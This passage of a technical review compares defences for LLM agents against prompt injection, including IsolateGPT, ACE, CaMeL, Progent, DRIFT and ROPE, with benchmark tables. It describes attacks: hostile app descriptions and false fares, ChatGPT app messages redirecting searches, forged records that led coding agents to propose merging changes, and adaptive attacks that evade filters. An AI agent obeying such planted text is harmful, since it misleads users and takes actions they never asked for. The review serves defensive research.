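|---|---|---|
| Its description | An app's account of itself with a rule for choosing apps | The plan leaves out MetroHail |
| Its answer | A false claim about all fare apps with a reason to stop the task | The user gets a vague error and no fare |
| Its answer | One app's output with an instruction about another's | The user sees a false, higher fare for MetroHail |

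In the last case, MetroHail returned a fare of $54, but the system reported $85. None of the attacks had to break out of a spoke. In the first attack, the hub's planner reads a hostile description. In the other two, a managing model in the hub reads each app's raw answer before deciding what to do next.

Wu and colleagues had listed false fares from a rival app among the attacks they wanted to prevent. In their paper, a spoke without an app combines the two answers, which is slightly different from the arrangement Li and colleagues found. That might protect the hub, but a model would still read both answers together, so text from QuickRide could affect how it reports MetroHail's fare. Li and colleagues present these attacks as demonstrations and give no success rates.

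### ACE plans without reading the tools

ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute. Its first planner reads the user's request but no information about the installed apps. It invents the *abstract apps* that the task seems to need, each with a name, a description and types for its inputs and outputs. It then writes a program that uses them, in a restricted version of Python. For the schedule task, the program might be:

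```
entries = CalendarReader(date=today)
text = ScheduleWriter(entries)
EmailSender(to="john.doe@company.com", body=text)
```

The planner may also receive a general summary of what the system can do, if the summary comes from a trusted source and contains no text from the apps.

A second stage matches each abstract app to an installed one. Software first discards installed apps whose descriptions aren't similar enough. A model then considers each remaining pair separately and decides whether the installed app could do the job. Because the model judges QuickRide and MetroHail in separate requests, QuickRide's description can't influence how it judges MetroHail. The model also writes a small translation layer in case the two apps in a pair expect their inputs in a different order or form.

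Before anything runs, software checks where private data would go. Each piece of data has a set of labels, such as "financial" or "personal", and each app has a set of labels it may receive. If an app with clearance $L(f)$ receives inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the plan must satisfy

$$L(x_1)\cup\cdots\cup L(x_n)\subseteq L(f).$$

A plan that sends bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data fails this check. The software also labels an app's output with every type of data the app is cleared to see, since a hostile app might include any of that data in its output.

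ACE's software also checks for leaks that appear only when a loop repeats. Suppose each pass sends a variable over the network and then loads bank details into it. The first pass sends nothing private, but the second sends the bank details. The software finds this leak by following the labels around the loop until they stop changing. If no choice of apps satisfies the rules, the system stops with an error.

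Finally, ACE runs the program and each app in separate containers, which are isolated environments with limited access to the computer. An app that reads files can get file access, while the other apps get none. A central process passes values between the containers and checks their types.

All three attacks failed against ACE. When QuickRide returned text where the program expected a price, the user saw an error for QuickRide and the correct fare for MetroHail. But the user's request in these tests named both apps, so the planner had reason to include both. With a more general request for a fare, the planner might create only one abstract fare app, which ACE would match to a single installed app. A misleading description could then still get QuickRide selected. QuickRide could also return a false price, because a type check accepts any number.

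### What ACE costs

Li and colleagues ran ACE on all of InjecAgent's attack cases, and it never called an app the attacker wanted it to call. This result is unsurprising, because the attacks were in the apps' responses, which ACE never shows to a planner. Only the QuickRide demonstration tested a malicious app description.

On the same cases, with the attacks present, they also measured how often ACE called the right app for the user's task:

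| Models | Matched the right app | Then ran without error | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3-mini | 86.1% | 99.2% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.6% | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 87.9% | 68.5% | 60.2% |

These figures measure only whether ACE called a suitable app, since the benchmark doesn't check the answer. With GPT-4o, nearly all the failures came from matching.

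On Agent Security Bench, ACE called a suitable app at least 86% of the time with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. It called an attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues don't count these as security failures, because each app's description fitted the user's task. In one trial, the user wanted to evaluate an investment and ACE chose a tool that claimed to analyse markets. This scoring is reasonable for a prompt injection test, but ACE doesn't protect a user who has installed a hostile tool with a plausible description.

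The LangChain tasks do check the final answer. Without attacks, ACE with GPT-4.1 got 95.0% of tasks right with one tool, 80.0% with 26, and 85.7% when it had to look up facts in a small database. Li and colleagues give no results for an unprotected agent on these tasks, so it isn't clear how much utility ACE loses.

*SPA* includes a similar abstract planner as an option. On AgentDojo, with no attacks and with label checks switched off, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks when the planner could read the tool descriptions and 14.1% when it couldn't. With the abstract planner, the agent completed no travel tasks, and about three quarters of all runs ended because the software couldn't match a tool the planner had invented to a real one.

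These results don't show that ACE itself would do as badly. SPA's developers used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and their planner invented tools from the user's request alone, whereas Li and colleagues also supplied a summary of the environment. Still, AgentDojo has dozens of specific tools, and a planner that has never seen them will often guess wrongly. The attacks in the SPA tests were in tool results, so the tests measured how much hiding tool descriptions hurts performance, but not how well it protects against attacks in those descriptions.

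Using GPT-4.1, ACE averaged 11.7 seconds per query on the one-tool tasks and 21.0 seconds on the 26-tool tasks. Li and colleagues quote 39.2 seconds for IsolateGPT with one tool and 126.7 seconds with 13. IsolateGPT's figures predate GPT-4.1, so some of the difference may be due to the model. ACE's cost per query rose from $0.01 with one tool to $0.27 with 26, mainly because a model has to judge so many pairs of apps.

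### When the message is ordinary language

ChatGPT's apps have much less isolation than either system. OpenAI launched them in October 2025, and by May 2026 there were 888. All the apps a user connects share one conversation, and the model can see their results, so the user can ask one app for a flight to Tokyo and then have another add the departure to a calendar.

To test the risks, Wang and colleagues built a malicious sightseeing app and a harmless hotel app and connected both to their own accounts. The user asks the first app for viewpoints in Tokyo. It returns a genuine list, but also uses a documented ChatGPT function to add a message to the conversation that falsely gives the destination as Osaka. When the user later asks for hotels, the model treats that message as the user's wishes and has the hotel app search in Osaka. The user will probably blame the hotel app, even though it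 correctly followed the model's instructions.

In a second version, the message made the model call the hotel app immediately, although the user hadn't asked for a hotel. Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models that Wang and colleagues tried, though one model needed different wording. They don't report how many attempts succeeded, so it is unclear how reliable the attack is. An attacker would have to get the app through OpenAI's review.

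Two undocumented options made the attack stronger. One gave an app's message the priority of a system instruction, and the other hid the message from the user. Wang and colleagues found no outside app that used either. They reported the problem in March 2026 to OpenAI, which ruled it out of scope for its vulnerability reward programme. The options still worked in May.

OpenAI could remove these options without breaking any documented feature. Removing the message function itself would be harder, because 75 apps use it, for example to ask the model to summarise results. Removing it also wouldn't solve the problem, because apps could still write descriptions and return answers.

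Wang and colleagues consider giving each app its own context, much as IsolateGPT does, and conclude that even this can't be completely secure. They compare this design with an operating system, which can pass a message between programs after checking its sender, recipient and size. The operating system doesn't need to understand the message's contents, so the contents can't change its decision.

A language model that checks an app's answer has to understand it. Suppose the hotel app returns a list of hotels with a note about where the user prefers to stay. The note could be a helpful explanation or an attempt to influence later searches. The model can only tell which from the note's meaning, but reading the note may influence the model. Running the two apps in separate processes doesn't prevent this, because the text has to cross the boundary to be useful.

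This argument is convincing for free text that a model with tools must read, but it doesn't apply to every message between apps. Software can check the type of a date or a price before delivering it, and it can pass text in a variable that the planner never reads, as in the dual LLM pattern. ACE shows that this works for tasks with a clear program. The difficulty remains when the next step depends on an explanation, such as a hotel's reply that the dates are available only if the guest changes rooms.

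### Several agents, one attacker

Developers can also split a task between several agents, such as one that reads, one that writes and one that sends. These agents may trust one another's output, but an agent that has read a stranger's email may repeat what the stranger wrote. Its output is then untrusted data for every agent that receives it.

IsolateGPT illustrates this, because each spoke has its own model and works much like a small agent. In the false-fare attack, QuickRide's model repeated the planted text word for word, much as the Explore Agent in Twin Agent did, and the managing model then followed it. So putting another model between the attacker and the tools doesn't remove the planted text.

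Separate roles help if ordinary software enforces different permissions for each one, as in the dual LLM pattern. A role that exists only in a prompt gives much weaker protection. Pirch and colleagues point out that safety instructions in an agent's setup files are only suggestions to the model, and that later text can override them. In all four agents they tested, file access controls ran at the same privilege level as input processing, so the agents lacked the basic separation that operating systems use.

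An agent can also use another agent's permissions by sending it requests. Suppose the reading agent can't send email but can ask the sending agent, in ordinary language, to do so. An attacker who controls the reading agent can then try to use the sending agent's tools. This is the "confused deputy" problem again, so a developer has to consider the agents as a group. If one agent reads untrusted text, another sees private data, a third can contact outsiders, and all three exchange free text, the group has the lethal trifecta even though no single agent does.

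Adding an agent to review the others' work has a similar weakness, because two copies of the same model that read the same text will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the reading agent and the reviewer each miss 10% of attacks. Only 1% would get past both if their failures were independent, but the full 10% would if they missed the same attacks. Chrome reduces this risk by showing its critic only the proposed action.

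Limits on what the agents may tell each other, such as *Kaer*'s fixed list of failure reports, are more dependable. In the schedule task, the reading agent could be limited to passing on each meeting's start and end times, and software could fix the recipient as John Doe. The agent would withhold meeting titles because they are free text that an outsider may have written, so John would learn when the user is busy but not what the meetings are about.

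## Comparative tests of the defences under attack

Most of the attack success rates given so far come from the defences' own developers, who each chose their own model, tasks and attacks, so the rates don't show which defence is stronger. An agent that let through 1% of attacks in one test may have faced weaker attacks, or used a more resistant model, than one that let through 4% in another.

Several research groups have since run different defences on the same tasks. Their results help assess whether a defence stops attackers from adding tool calls, whether it stops them from corrupting the values in calls the user wanted, and whether it leaves the agent useful. Most benchmarks mainly test for added calls, so a low attack success rate may be weak evidence that a defence protects those values or keeps the agent useful.

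### Mistaking an outsider's text for a trusted record

Choi and colleagues use the term *agent data injection* for their attacks in which a model mistakes untrusted text for trusted data. In the notation of the first section, such an attack works when

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T,\,D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T \,\|\, D_A,\,D_U)).$$

On the right, the attacker's text $D_A$ has joined the trusted data $D_T$, while the instructions $I$ are unchanged.

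Tools usually return records in which punctuation separates one part from the next. An attacker can write an email whose body resembles a second record, apparently from someone the user trusts. A parser would treat all of it as the body of one email, but the model may process it as two emails. Choi and colleagues found that the imitation doesn't have to be exact, since models accepted punctuation that a parser would reject.

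In the first test, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received single tool results and answered simple questions, such as who had written the first comment. The attack changed the answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, depending on the model. With the page structures that browser agents read, it succeeded in 33.3% to 100% of cases.

The attacks also worked on the products Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which are coding agents that can review a proposed code change and then merge it into a project. In each case, the agent treated part of the change's description as the result of a review step it had never run, concluded that the change was harmless and proposed to merge it. All three products prompted the user for approval, but the reasoning they displayed was about the harmless version of the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have acknowledged the reports.

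### The same 108 attacks against each defence

Choi and colleagues then added 108 attacks of this kind to AgentDojo and ran them against GPT-5.2 on 96 of the benchmark's user tasks. For comparison, they also ran 935 of AgentDojo's ordinary instruction injections. The table shows how often the attacks on values succeeded:

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 108 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 53 | 49.1% |
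| Prompt Guard 2, a filter | 54 | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that reviews the agent's actions | 49 | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | 44 | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | 31 | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 27 | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 25 | 23.1% |
| Progent | 24 | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0 | 0% |

The ordinary injections succeeded in 0.2% of cases against the unprotected agent and at most 0.7% with any defence. GPT-5.2's training had already stopped nearly all of them, so the test can't show that an architecture helps against added tool calls. The injections were also fixed texts that AgentDojo had used for years, and an attacker who adapted to GPT-5.2 would probably do better.

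IsolateGPT keeps apps apart, but the plan still passes values between them, and those values can be false. CaMeL without policies is close to the dual LLM pattern, so its quarantined model can still return the attacker's value, as in the wrong-address example. Progent stopped an attack when one of its rules restricted the affected argument, but often no rule did.

Choi and colleagues found that a bug had kept CaMeL's normal policies from doing much better than no policies. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the software dropped the label that marked the result as untrusted, so the policy allowed the call that used the value. They reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. Strict mode, which also labels values according to the branches they depend on, stopped all 108 attacks. Because of the bug, the test doesn't show how well the normal policies would otherwise work,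 or whether an agent needs the extra labels for branches.

CaMeL had another advantage over Progent, which checks only tool calls. The researchers extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer, and an attack could count as successful if that answer contained false information. The extension may also have prevented CaMeL from completing some legitimate tasks.

The differences between Progent, CaMeL with normal policies and CaMeL without policies are one to three attacks, so they mean very little. Zero successes also leave some uncertainty. If each attack had an independent chance $p$ of success, the probability of seeing none in 108 would be

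$$(1-p)^{108},$$

which is 5% when $p$ is about 2.7%. The true success rate for similar attacks could therefore be near 3%. It could be higher for attacks written specifically against strict mode, since every defence in this test faced the same 108.

Without attacks, the agent completed 86.5% of the user tasks (83 tasks) when unprotected, 81.4% with Progent and 36.5% (35 tasks) with CaMeL in strict mode. Progent stopped a little over half of the attacks that had worked on the unprotected agent, and CaMeL in strict mode stopped all of them.

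Randomised field names require no policies and did almost as well as Progent, with a utility of 83.3%. The software adds an unpredictable code to each field name, such as "sender", and the prompt includes an instruction to trust only names with the right code. An attacker who can't guess the code therefore can't easily forge a field. The method failed when the agent processed a whole list. When asked to total all transactions, for example, the agent might include a fake one even though its fields had no code.

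The two defences that look for suspicious text or behaviour gave little protection. Prompt Guard 2 detected 34.9% of the ordinary injections but none of the attacks on values, which contain no instruction to detect. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 cases for human review and gave the right reason in only one. It compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and in these attacks the agent was still doing what the user had asked.

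### AutoDojo's adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they tested with adaptive attacks, but none of the twelve fixed a plan in advance, tracked data labels or restricted tool calls. The ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested with AutoDojo include four that do at least one of these things, among them Progent and CaMeL.

The third is DRIFT, which predicts the tool calls from the user's request. During the task, it uses a model to judge any departure from that prediction, and it tries to remove injected instructions from tool results. The fourth, ROPE, traces the source of each sensitive argument and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content instead of the user. Some of AutoDojo's developers also worked on DRIFT or ROPE, so its test of those two isn't fully independent.

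AutoDojo's attacker is a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It receives a ranked list of earlier attack texts with their success rates, but is not told which defence the agent has. In each round it analyses why some texts did better than others, writes a new one, and receives a score for it. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the best new text.

A real attacker usually can't know what the user will ask, so the text has to work for many requests. Let $C$ be the set of user requests that lead the agent to read the same item, such as a hotel review. The score of an attack text $x$ is

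$$S_C(x)=\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}[\text{the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case } c],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. An attacker could learn this number without any access to the agent, for example by counting payments that arrive.

The test used 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel workplaces. The researchers left out the office workplace because its long documents often made agents fail at both the user's task and the attacker's. In each cell, the first number is the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack and the second is AutoDojo's:

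| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% / 52.4% | 8.2% / 7.7% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 6.4% / 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% / 8.7% | 1.8% / 1.5% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 1.8% / 1.8% | 0.5% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% / 34.7% | 1.5% / 3.6% | 3.9% / 9.0% | 0.3% / 0.3% | 3.3% / 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% / 16.5% | 2.8% / 4.6% | 1.3% / 2.8% | 0.8% / 0.5% | 1.5% / 1.5% |
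| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% / 1.8% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.3% / 1.5% | 0.3% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% |

AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the fixed attack because its rules don't allow it to return a text it started with. A real attacker could use whichever attack works better, so the higher number in each cell is the better measure of risk.

Even then, adaptation helped the attacker little against these four systems, but filters did much worse. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo raised attack success from 7.2% to 15.4% against the ProtectAI filter and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a model that deletes injected instructions from tool results. It could do this by writing ordinary-looking text. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the agent mistook the attacker's payment details for the real ones. Those details contained no instruction for a filter to detect.

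DRIFT was the only one of the four systems on which AutoDojo at least doubled attack success with every model. Ma and colleagues attribute this to DRIFT's reliance, during a task, on models that an attacker can mislead with text. Their figures may understate the problem because, to save money, they developed the attacks against DRIFT and Progent with a cheaper model in that role, then measured success with GPT-4o.

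Between 0% and 1.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and all the successful ones were in AgentDojo's travel tasks. Garby and colleagues found in the developers' results that AgentDojo can count an attack on these tasks as successful when the agent merely quotes a hotel review, so some of these cases may not be real failures.

Claude Haiku 4.5 itself resisted nearly every attack, so its results are almost no use for judging the defences. The other results are also limited, because Ma and colleagues ran each test only once, and they warn against drawing conclusions from small differences. AutoDojo also ran for only six rounds, so a more persistent attacker might find an attack that it missed.

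*APEX* reports a less favourable result for CaMeL. APEX's developers adapted AutoDojo to part of Agent Security Bench, where attack success against CaMeL rose from 10.75% with the original attacks to 26.25% with the adaptive ones. The increase is hard to explain from CaMeL's design, because its planner doesn't read the tool results that contain the attacks. However, the benchmark lists the attacker's tools with the legitimate ones, so a planner could choose one by mistake. CaMeL also has no policies for this benchmark, so the testers had to supply their own, and a different policy might have blocked more calls. On AgentDojo itself, they found that AutoDojo added little to the original attacks.

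### How precisely the user states the task

Ma and colleagues also sorted the 57 tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. In a *fully specified* task, the user gives the action and every detail. In a *parameter-open* task, the user gives the action but the agent has to look up a detail. The schedule task is parameter-open because the body of the email comes from the calendar. In an *action-open* task, outside text determines what the agent should do.

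These are the success rates on GPT-4o-mini:

| Type of task | Example request | No defence, fixed attack | PIGuard, AutoDojo | Progent, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change my address to this one | 43.3% | 17.3% | 3.1% |
| Parameter-open | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% | 31.1% | 10.1% |
| Action-open | Do everything on my online to-do list | 87.5% | 54.2% | 8.3% |

Attacks succeed more often against an unprotected agent, or one protected by a filter, when the user leaves more of the task unspecified. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever a web page lists, an attacker only has to add a plausible item to the list.

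With Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attack success stayed at or below 11% for every type of task. On many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allow only read-only tools, which stops an attacker from making a payment. This restriction presumably also stops the agent from making a payment that was on the user's real to-do list. In that case, the two defences are secure because they block the kind of request that an earlier section described as impossible to plan.

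The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Only 4 of the 57 tasks are action-open. The types are also unevenly spread across the workplaces, with no action-open tasks in travel and no fully specified ones in Slack, so part of the difference between types may come from the workplace. In banking, which has all three types, AutoDojo succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence in 13.9% of fully specified cases, 23.2% of parameter-open cases and 66.7% of action-open cases. The last figure comes from a single user task with nine attacks.

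In a second set of tasks, the pattern also appeared for shopping and GitHub, but not for everyday tasks such as managing email and paying bills. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, attacks on the everyday tasks succeeded more than 66% of the time, whatever the user had specified. The agent apparently followed much the same steps in all of these tasks, so it read similar amounts of planted text.

### Independent tests of Progent

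Shi and colleagues' own adaptive attacks on the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded in roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of cases. Narisetty and colleagues tried similar attacks on a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. They ran the test three times, using the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments.

The adaptive attack disguised a malicious action as a harmless step the user had already approved, so that the rule writer would allow it.

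| Workplace | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues don't take this as proof that Progent is robust, because they suspect that the wording meant to reassure the rule writer also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. The low success rate may therefore be due to a weak attack.

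They list other caveats. They tried only one adaptive template and didn't test gradient attacks or attacks that use only permitted tools. The sample was small and the work isn't peer-reviewed. The office tasks don't help compare the defences, because Qwen followed none of the injections in them even without a defence. Without those tasks, the three averages would be about 39%, 6% and 4%. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, a company building its own security tools on the same principle as Progent.

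Progent reduced the share of user tasks that Qwen completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Ma and colleagues found a smaller loss, at most about 11 percentage points, with stronger models and no attacks. The difference may be partly because Qwen has to write a precise rule for every tool and probably often gets it wrong.

More attacks got past Progent in other tests. Shi and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. APEX's developers, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, measured 14.26% on the benchmark's tests of injections in tool results. They also found that Progent's utility without attacks was 52.9%, compared with 88.2% for the unprotected agent. They were testing a competitor, but they used Progent's own rule generator.

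*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. The attacks succeeded 9.8% to 24.8% of the time against Progent, depending on the measurement. This range includes the 22.2% that Choi and colleagues found for corrupted values. Both results fit Progent's design, which isn't meant to stop attacks that use only permitted calls.

*INFUSE* (2026) tests the defences on agents that write free-form shell commands instead of structured tool calls. The researchers rebuilt Progent's rules for this setting, and on three of the four models with utility measurements, one measure of utility lost between 64% and 75% of its original value. Attack success with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. It is odd for a checkpoint to make attacks more successful, and the adaptation may be the cause. A check based on CaMeL reduced utility less but barely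 changed attack success. The researchers limit both conclusions to their own versions of the defences, which lacked components such as CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model.

### Open-ended tasks

AgentDojo's tasks suit defences that plan in advance, since few of them require the agent to change its plan midway. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. A typical AgentDyn task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and gives the agent 33 tools instead of 20.

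Every task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page may tell the customer to log in first, and an agent that ignores all instructions in outside text will fail to complete the purchase. AgentDojo has few such instructions, so a defence can do well there by rejecting every instruction it finds. Whether an instruction is legitimate may depend on where it appears, since the same sentence deserves more trust in a shop's own menu than in a customer's review.

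CaMeL completed none of the user tasks with any model in this test, with or without attacks. No attack succeeded either, but that doesn't count in its favour when it couldn't do the tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to its reliance on a plan written at the start. Missing policies could also have contributed. Ma and colleagues chose not to test CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would need extensive new policies.

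Ma and colleagues did run the other three systems on AgentDyn. The attack columns again give the fixed attack first and AutoDojo second:

| Defence | Utility without attacks, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Utility without attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 51.1% / 59.1% | 36.7% | 52.0% / 50.5% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 15.2% / 12.7% | 1.7% | 7.1% / 4.1% |
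| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.6% / 7.7% | 18.3% | 2.9% / 5.9% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 2.1% / 2.9% | 25.0% | 1.6% / 0.7% |

Progent did worst on both utility and security. With GPT-4o-mini it completed 4 of the 60 user tasks, and the fixed attack still succeeded in 15.2% of cases. Li and colleagues attribute the low utility to the larger number of tools, which makes it harder for a model to write accurate rules. DRIFT completed 11 tasks with each model. Three of AgentDyn's developers also worked on DRIFT, so they had no obvious motive to make the benchmark hard for it.

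ROPE's results are the most encouraging. It checks where the sensitive arguments of a tool call came from and doesn't require a complete plan, so the agent can adapt to unexpected results. But its developers ran this test, so ROPE still needs an independent one. The agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash also completed about a third fewer tasks with ROPE than without protection.

AgentDyn is as one-sided as AgentDojo, but in the opposite direction. All of its tasks need a new plan, but many everyday requests, including the schedule task, don't. CaMeL's 0% is good evidence that it can't do open-ended work in its present form, though a user with simpler requests would see a smaller loss.

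### How much utility CaMeL gives up

Ma and colleagues measured these utilities on the 57 AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack:

| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 49.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 66.7% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 59.6% | 38.6% |
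| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 45.6% | 40.4% |

CaMeL kept between 39% and 68% of the unprotected agent's utility, and Progent kept between 88% and 95%. ROPE lost at most about 16 percentage points of utility with any model. CaMeL let through the fewest attacks overall, so these results support the common view that stronger protection reduces utility more. DRIFT is an exception, because it usually lost far more utility than Progent without being clearly more secure.

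*AttriGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, reports similar results for CaMeL on AgentDojo: no successful attacks with four fixed attack texts, and a utility of 37% to 38% on two models when there were no attacks. *Beyond Instruction Override* reports an even lower utility of 13.3%, with attack success between 1.0% and 1.7%, on a different benchmark for which the researchers wrote CaMeL's policies themselves. In the same test, the full version of DRIFT completed 88.9% of the tasks and let through between 2.5% and 13.3% of attacks, a much better balance between utility and security than on AgentDojo.

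CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller loss under attack, from 84% to 77%. They used the reasoning model o3, a better planner, which probably explains some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because APEX's developers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with DeepSeek V4 Flash and measured a utility of 76.3%, about twice the 38.6% that Ma and colleagues found with the same model.

The office tasks that Ma and colleagues left out don't explain this gap either. A utility of 76.3% means CaMeL completed 74 of the 97 tasks. Even if those included all 40 office tasks, CaMeL completed at least 34 of the other 57, whereas Ma and colleagues counted 22. The unprotected agent did about equally well in both tests, so the gap probably comes from how each group set up CaMeL. Policies are one possible cause, since CaMeL completed far fewer banking tasks when Garby and colleagues switched its policies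 on.

APEX's developers counted every request for the user's approval as a refusal, so CaMeL might have completed more tasks if a person had been there to approve the legitimate calls.

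## Effects on reliability, cost and scale

Most of the defences in the previous section reduced the share of tasks an agent completed, even without an attack. But in 2023, before most of these defences existed, two research groups separated planning from tool results to make agents cheaper and faster, and in some of their tests the agents also answered correctly more often.

### Twenty steps in a row

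If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, an agent completes a $k$-step task with probability $p^k$. At 98% per step, it completes 96% of two-step tasks, such as reading a calendar and sending an email. It completes about 87% of seven-step tasks, roughly the average length in AgentDyn, and 67% of twenty-step tasks. To complete 95% of twenty-step tasks, it would need to succeed at 99.7% of steps.

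This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task and that nobody notices it. Suppose instead that software checks each step, detects a share $c$ of the failures, and has the agent try once more. If a step fails with probability $q$, and the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance that the step still goes wrong is

$$q(1-c)+c\,q^2.$$

With $q=0.02$ and a check that detects every failure, the agent completes 99% of twenty-step tasks. If the check detects only half of the failures, the agent completes 81%. Some failures are easier to check for than others. Software can detect that a calendar service returned an error, but can't easily detect that the agent summarised the wrong day.

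Second attempts often aren't independent either. An agent that misinterpreted a tool's description will probably do so again, which may be why five attempts at the computer-use tasks solved far fewer of them than five independent attempts would have. Some steps also can't be repeated safely. An agent can read a calendar twice without harm, but if it repeats a payment because the confirmation was lost, the user may pay twice.

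Dependence between steps can raise or lower the share of twenty-step tasks an agent completes. The share will be above 67% if the agent's mistakes are concentrated in a few hard tasks, and below 67% if one mistake makes the next more likely. An ordinary agent is at some risk of compounding its mistakes because each one stays in the context, where the model reads it again before every later step.

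### The cost of rereading

Rereading also costs money. Suppose an agent makes twenty calls one at a time, and each returns 2,000 tokens. The model reads the first result after the first call and again after each of the other nineteen. It rereads the second result eighteen times, and so on. For $k$ results of $n$ tokens each, the rereading comes to

$$n\bigl((k-1)+(k-2)+\dots+1\bigr)=\frac{n\,k(k-1)}{2}$$

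tokens, or 380,000 in this example. If the model read each result only once, it would process 40,000 tokens in total. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the rereading. The model also rereads the system prompt, the tool descriptions and its own earlier output on every pass.

*Caching* makes rereading cheaper. A language model computes internal values for each token it reads, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. A provider can store the values and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. This works well for agents, because their software normally only adds to the end of the message list. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, rereading 380,000 of them would cost as much as reading 38,000 new ones.

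The saving from caching depends on the beginning of the context staying the same. If the software deletes an old tool result or changes the list of tools at the top, the provider has to recompute everything after the change. Caching also doesn't shorten the context, so old results can still distract the model, and text an attacker planted in them can still influence it.

### ReWOO

In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the rereading altogether. They compared their system with ReAct, a widely used version of the ordinary loop in which the model also writes a thought before each call.

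ReWOO divides this work into three parts. A *planner* reads the question and writes all the steps at once, with a numbered placeholder for each result it doesn't have yet. A *worker* runs the tools and fills in the placeholders. A *solver* then writes the answer from the plan and the results. The name is short for "reasoning without observation", because the planner never receives a tool result.

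ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on six sets of questions when both ran on GPT-3.5. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question and ReAct used 9,795. ReWOO was also slightly more accurate, at 42.4% compared with 40.8%. Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 4.4 percentage points, but the gains in their results for the six sets average only 2.6 points. The larger figure seems to be the relative improvement.

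It may seem odd that an agent does better when it plans without looking. Xu and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers from each system on HotpotQA and sometimes found more than one problem in the same run:

| Problem | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning went astray | 76 | 51 |
| Tool didn't find the needed information | 20 | 29 |
| Ran out of context | 18 | 0 |
| Had the right evidence but gave the wrong answer | 3 | 11 |
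| Question was ambiguous or its official answer was wrong | 17 | 17 |

ReAct often went wrong after a bad tool result. If one tool failed, it tried a second, and if that failed too, it went back to the first, sometimes repeating this until it reached GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens. ReWOO couldn't get stuck in this loop because its plan was complete before any tool ran. But its plans sometimes relied on missing information, such as a person's age that an article didn't give.

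Xu and colleagues also made every tool return a message that it had found no evidence. ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero and ReWOO's to 13.2%. Both scores were below the 37.8% that the same model achieved without tools, though Xu and colleagues describe ReWOO as relatively robust.

A separate planner can also be a smaller model. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 successful plans from GPT-3.5. The smaller model matched GPT-3.5 as the planner on three sets of questions. However, these questions needed only short plans, unlike the computer-use tasks on which weak planners did badly.

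### Running calls in parallel

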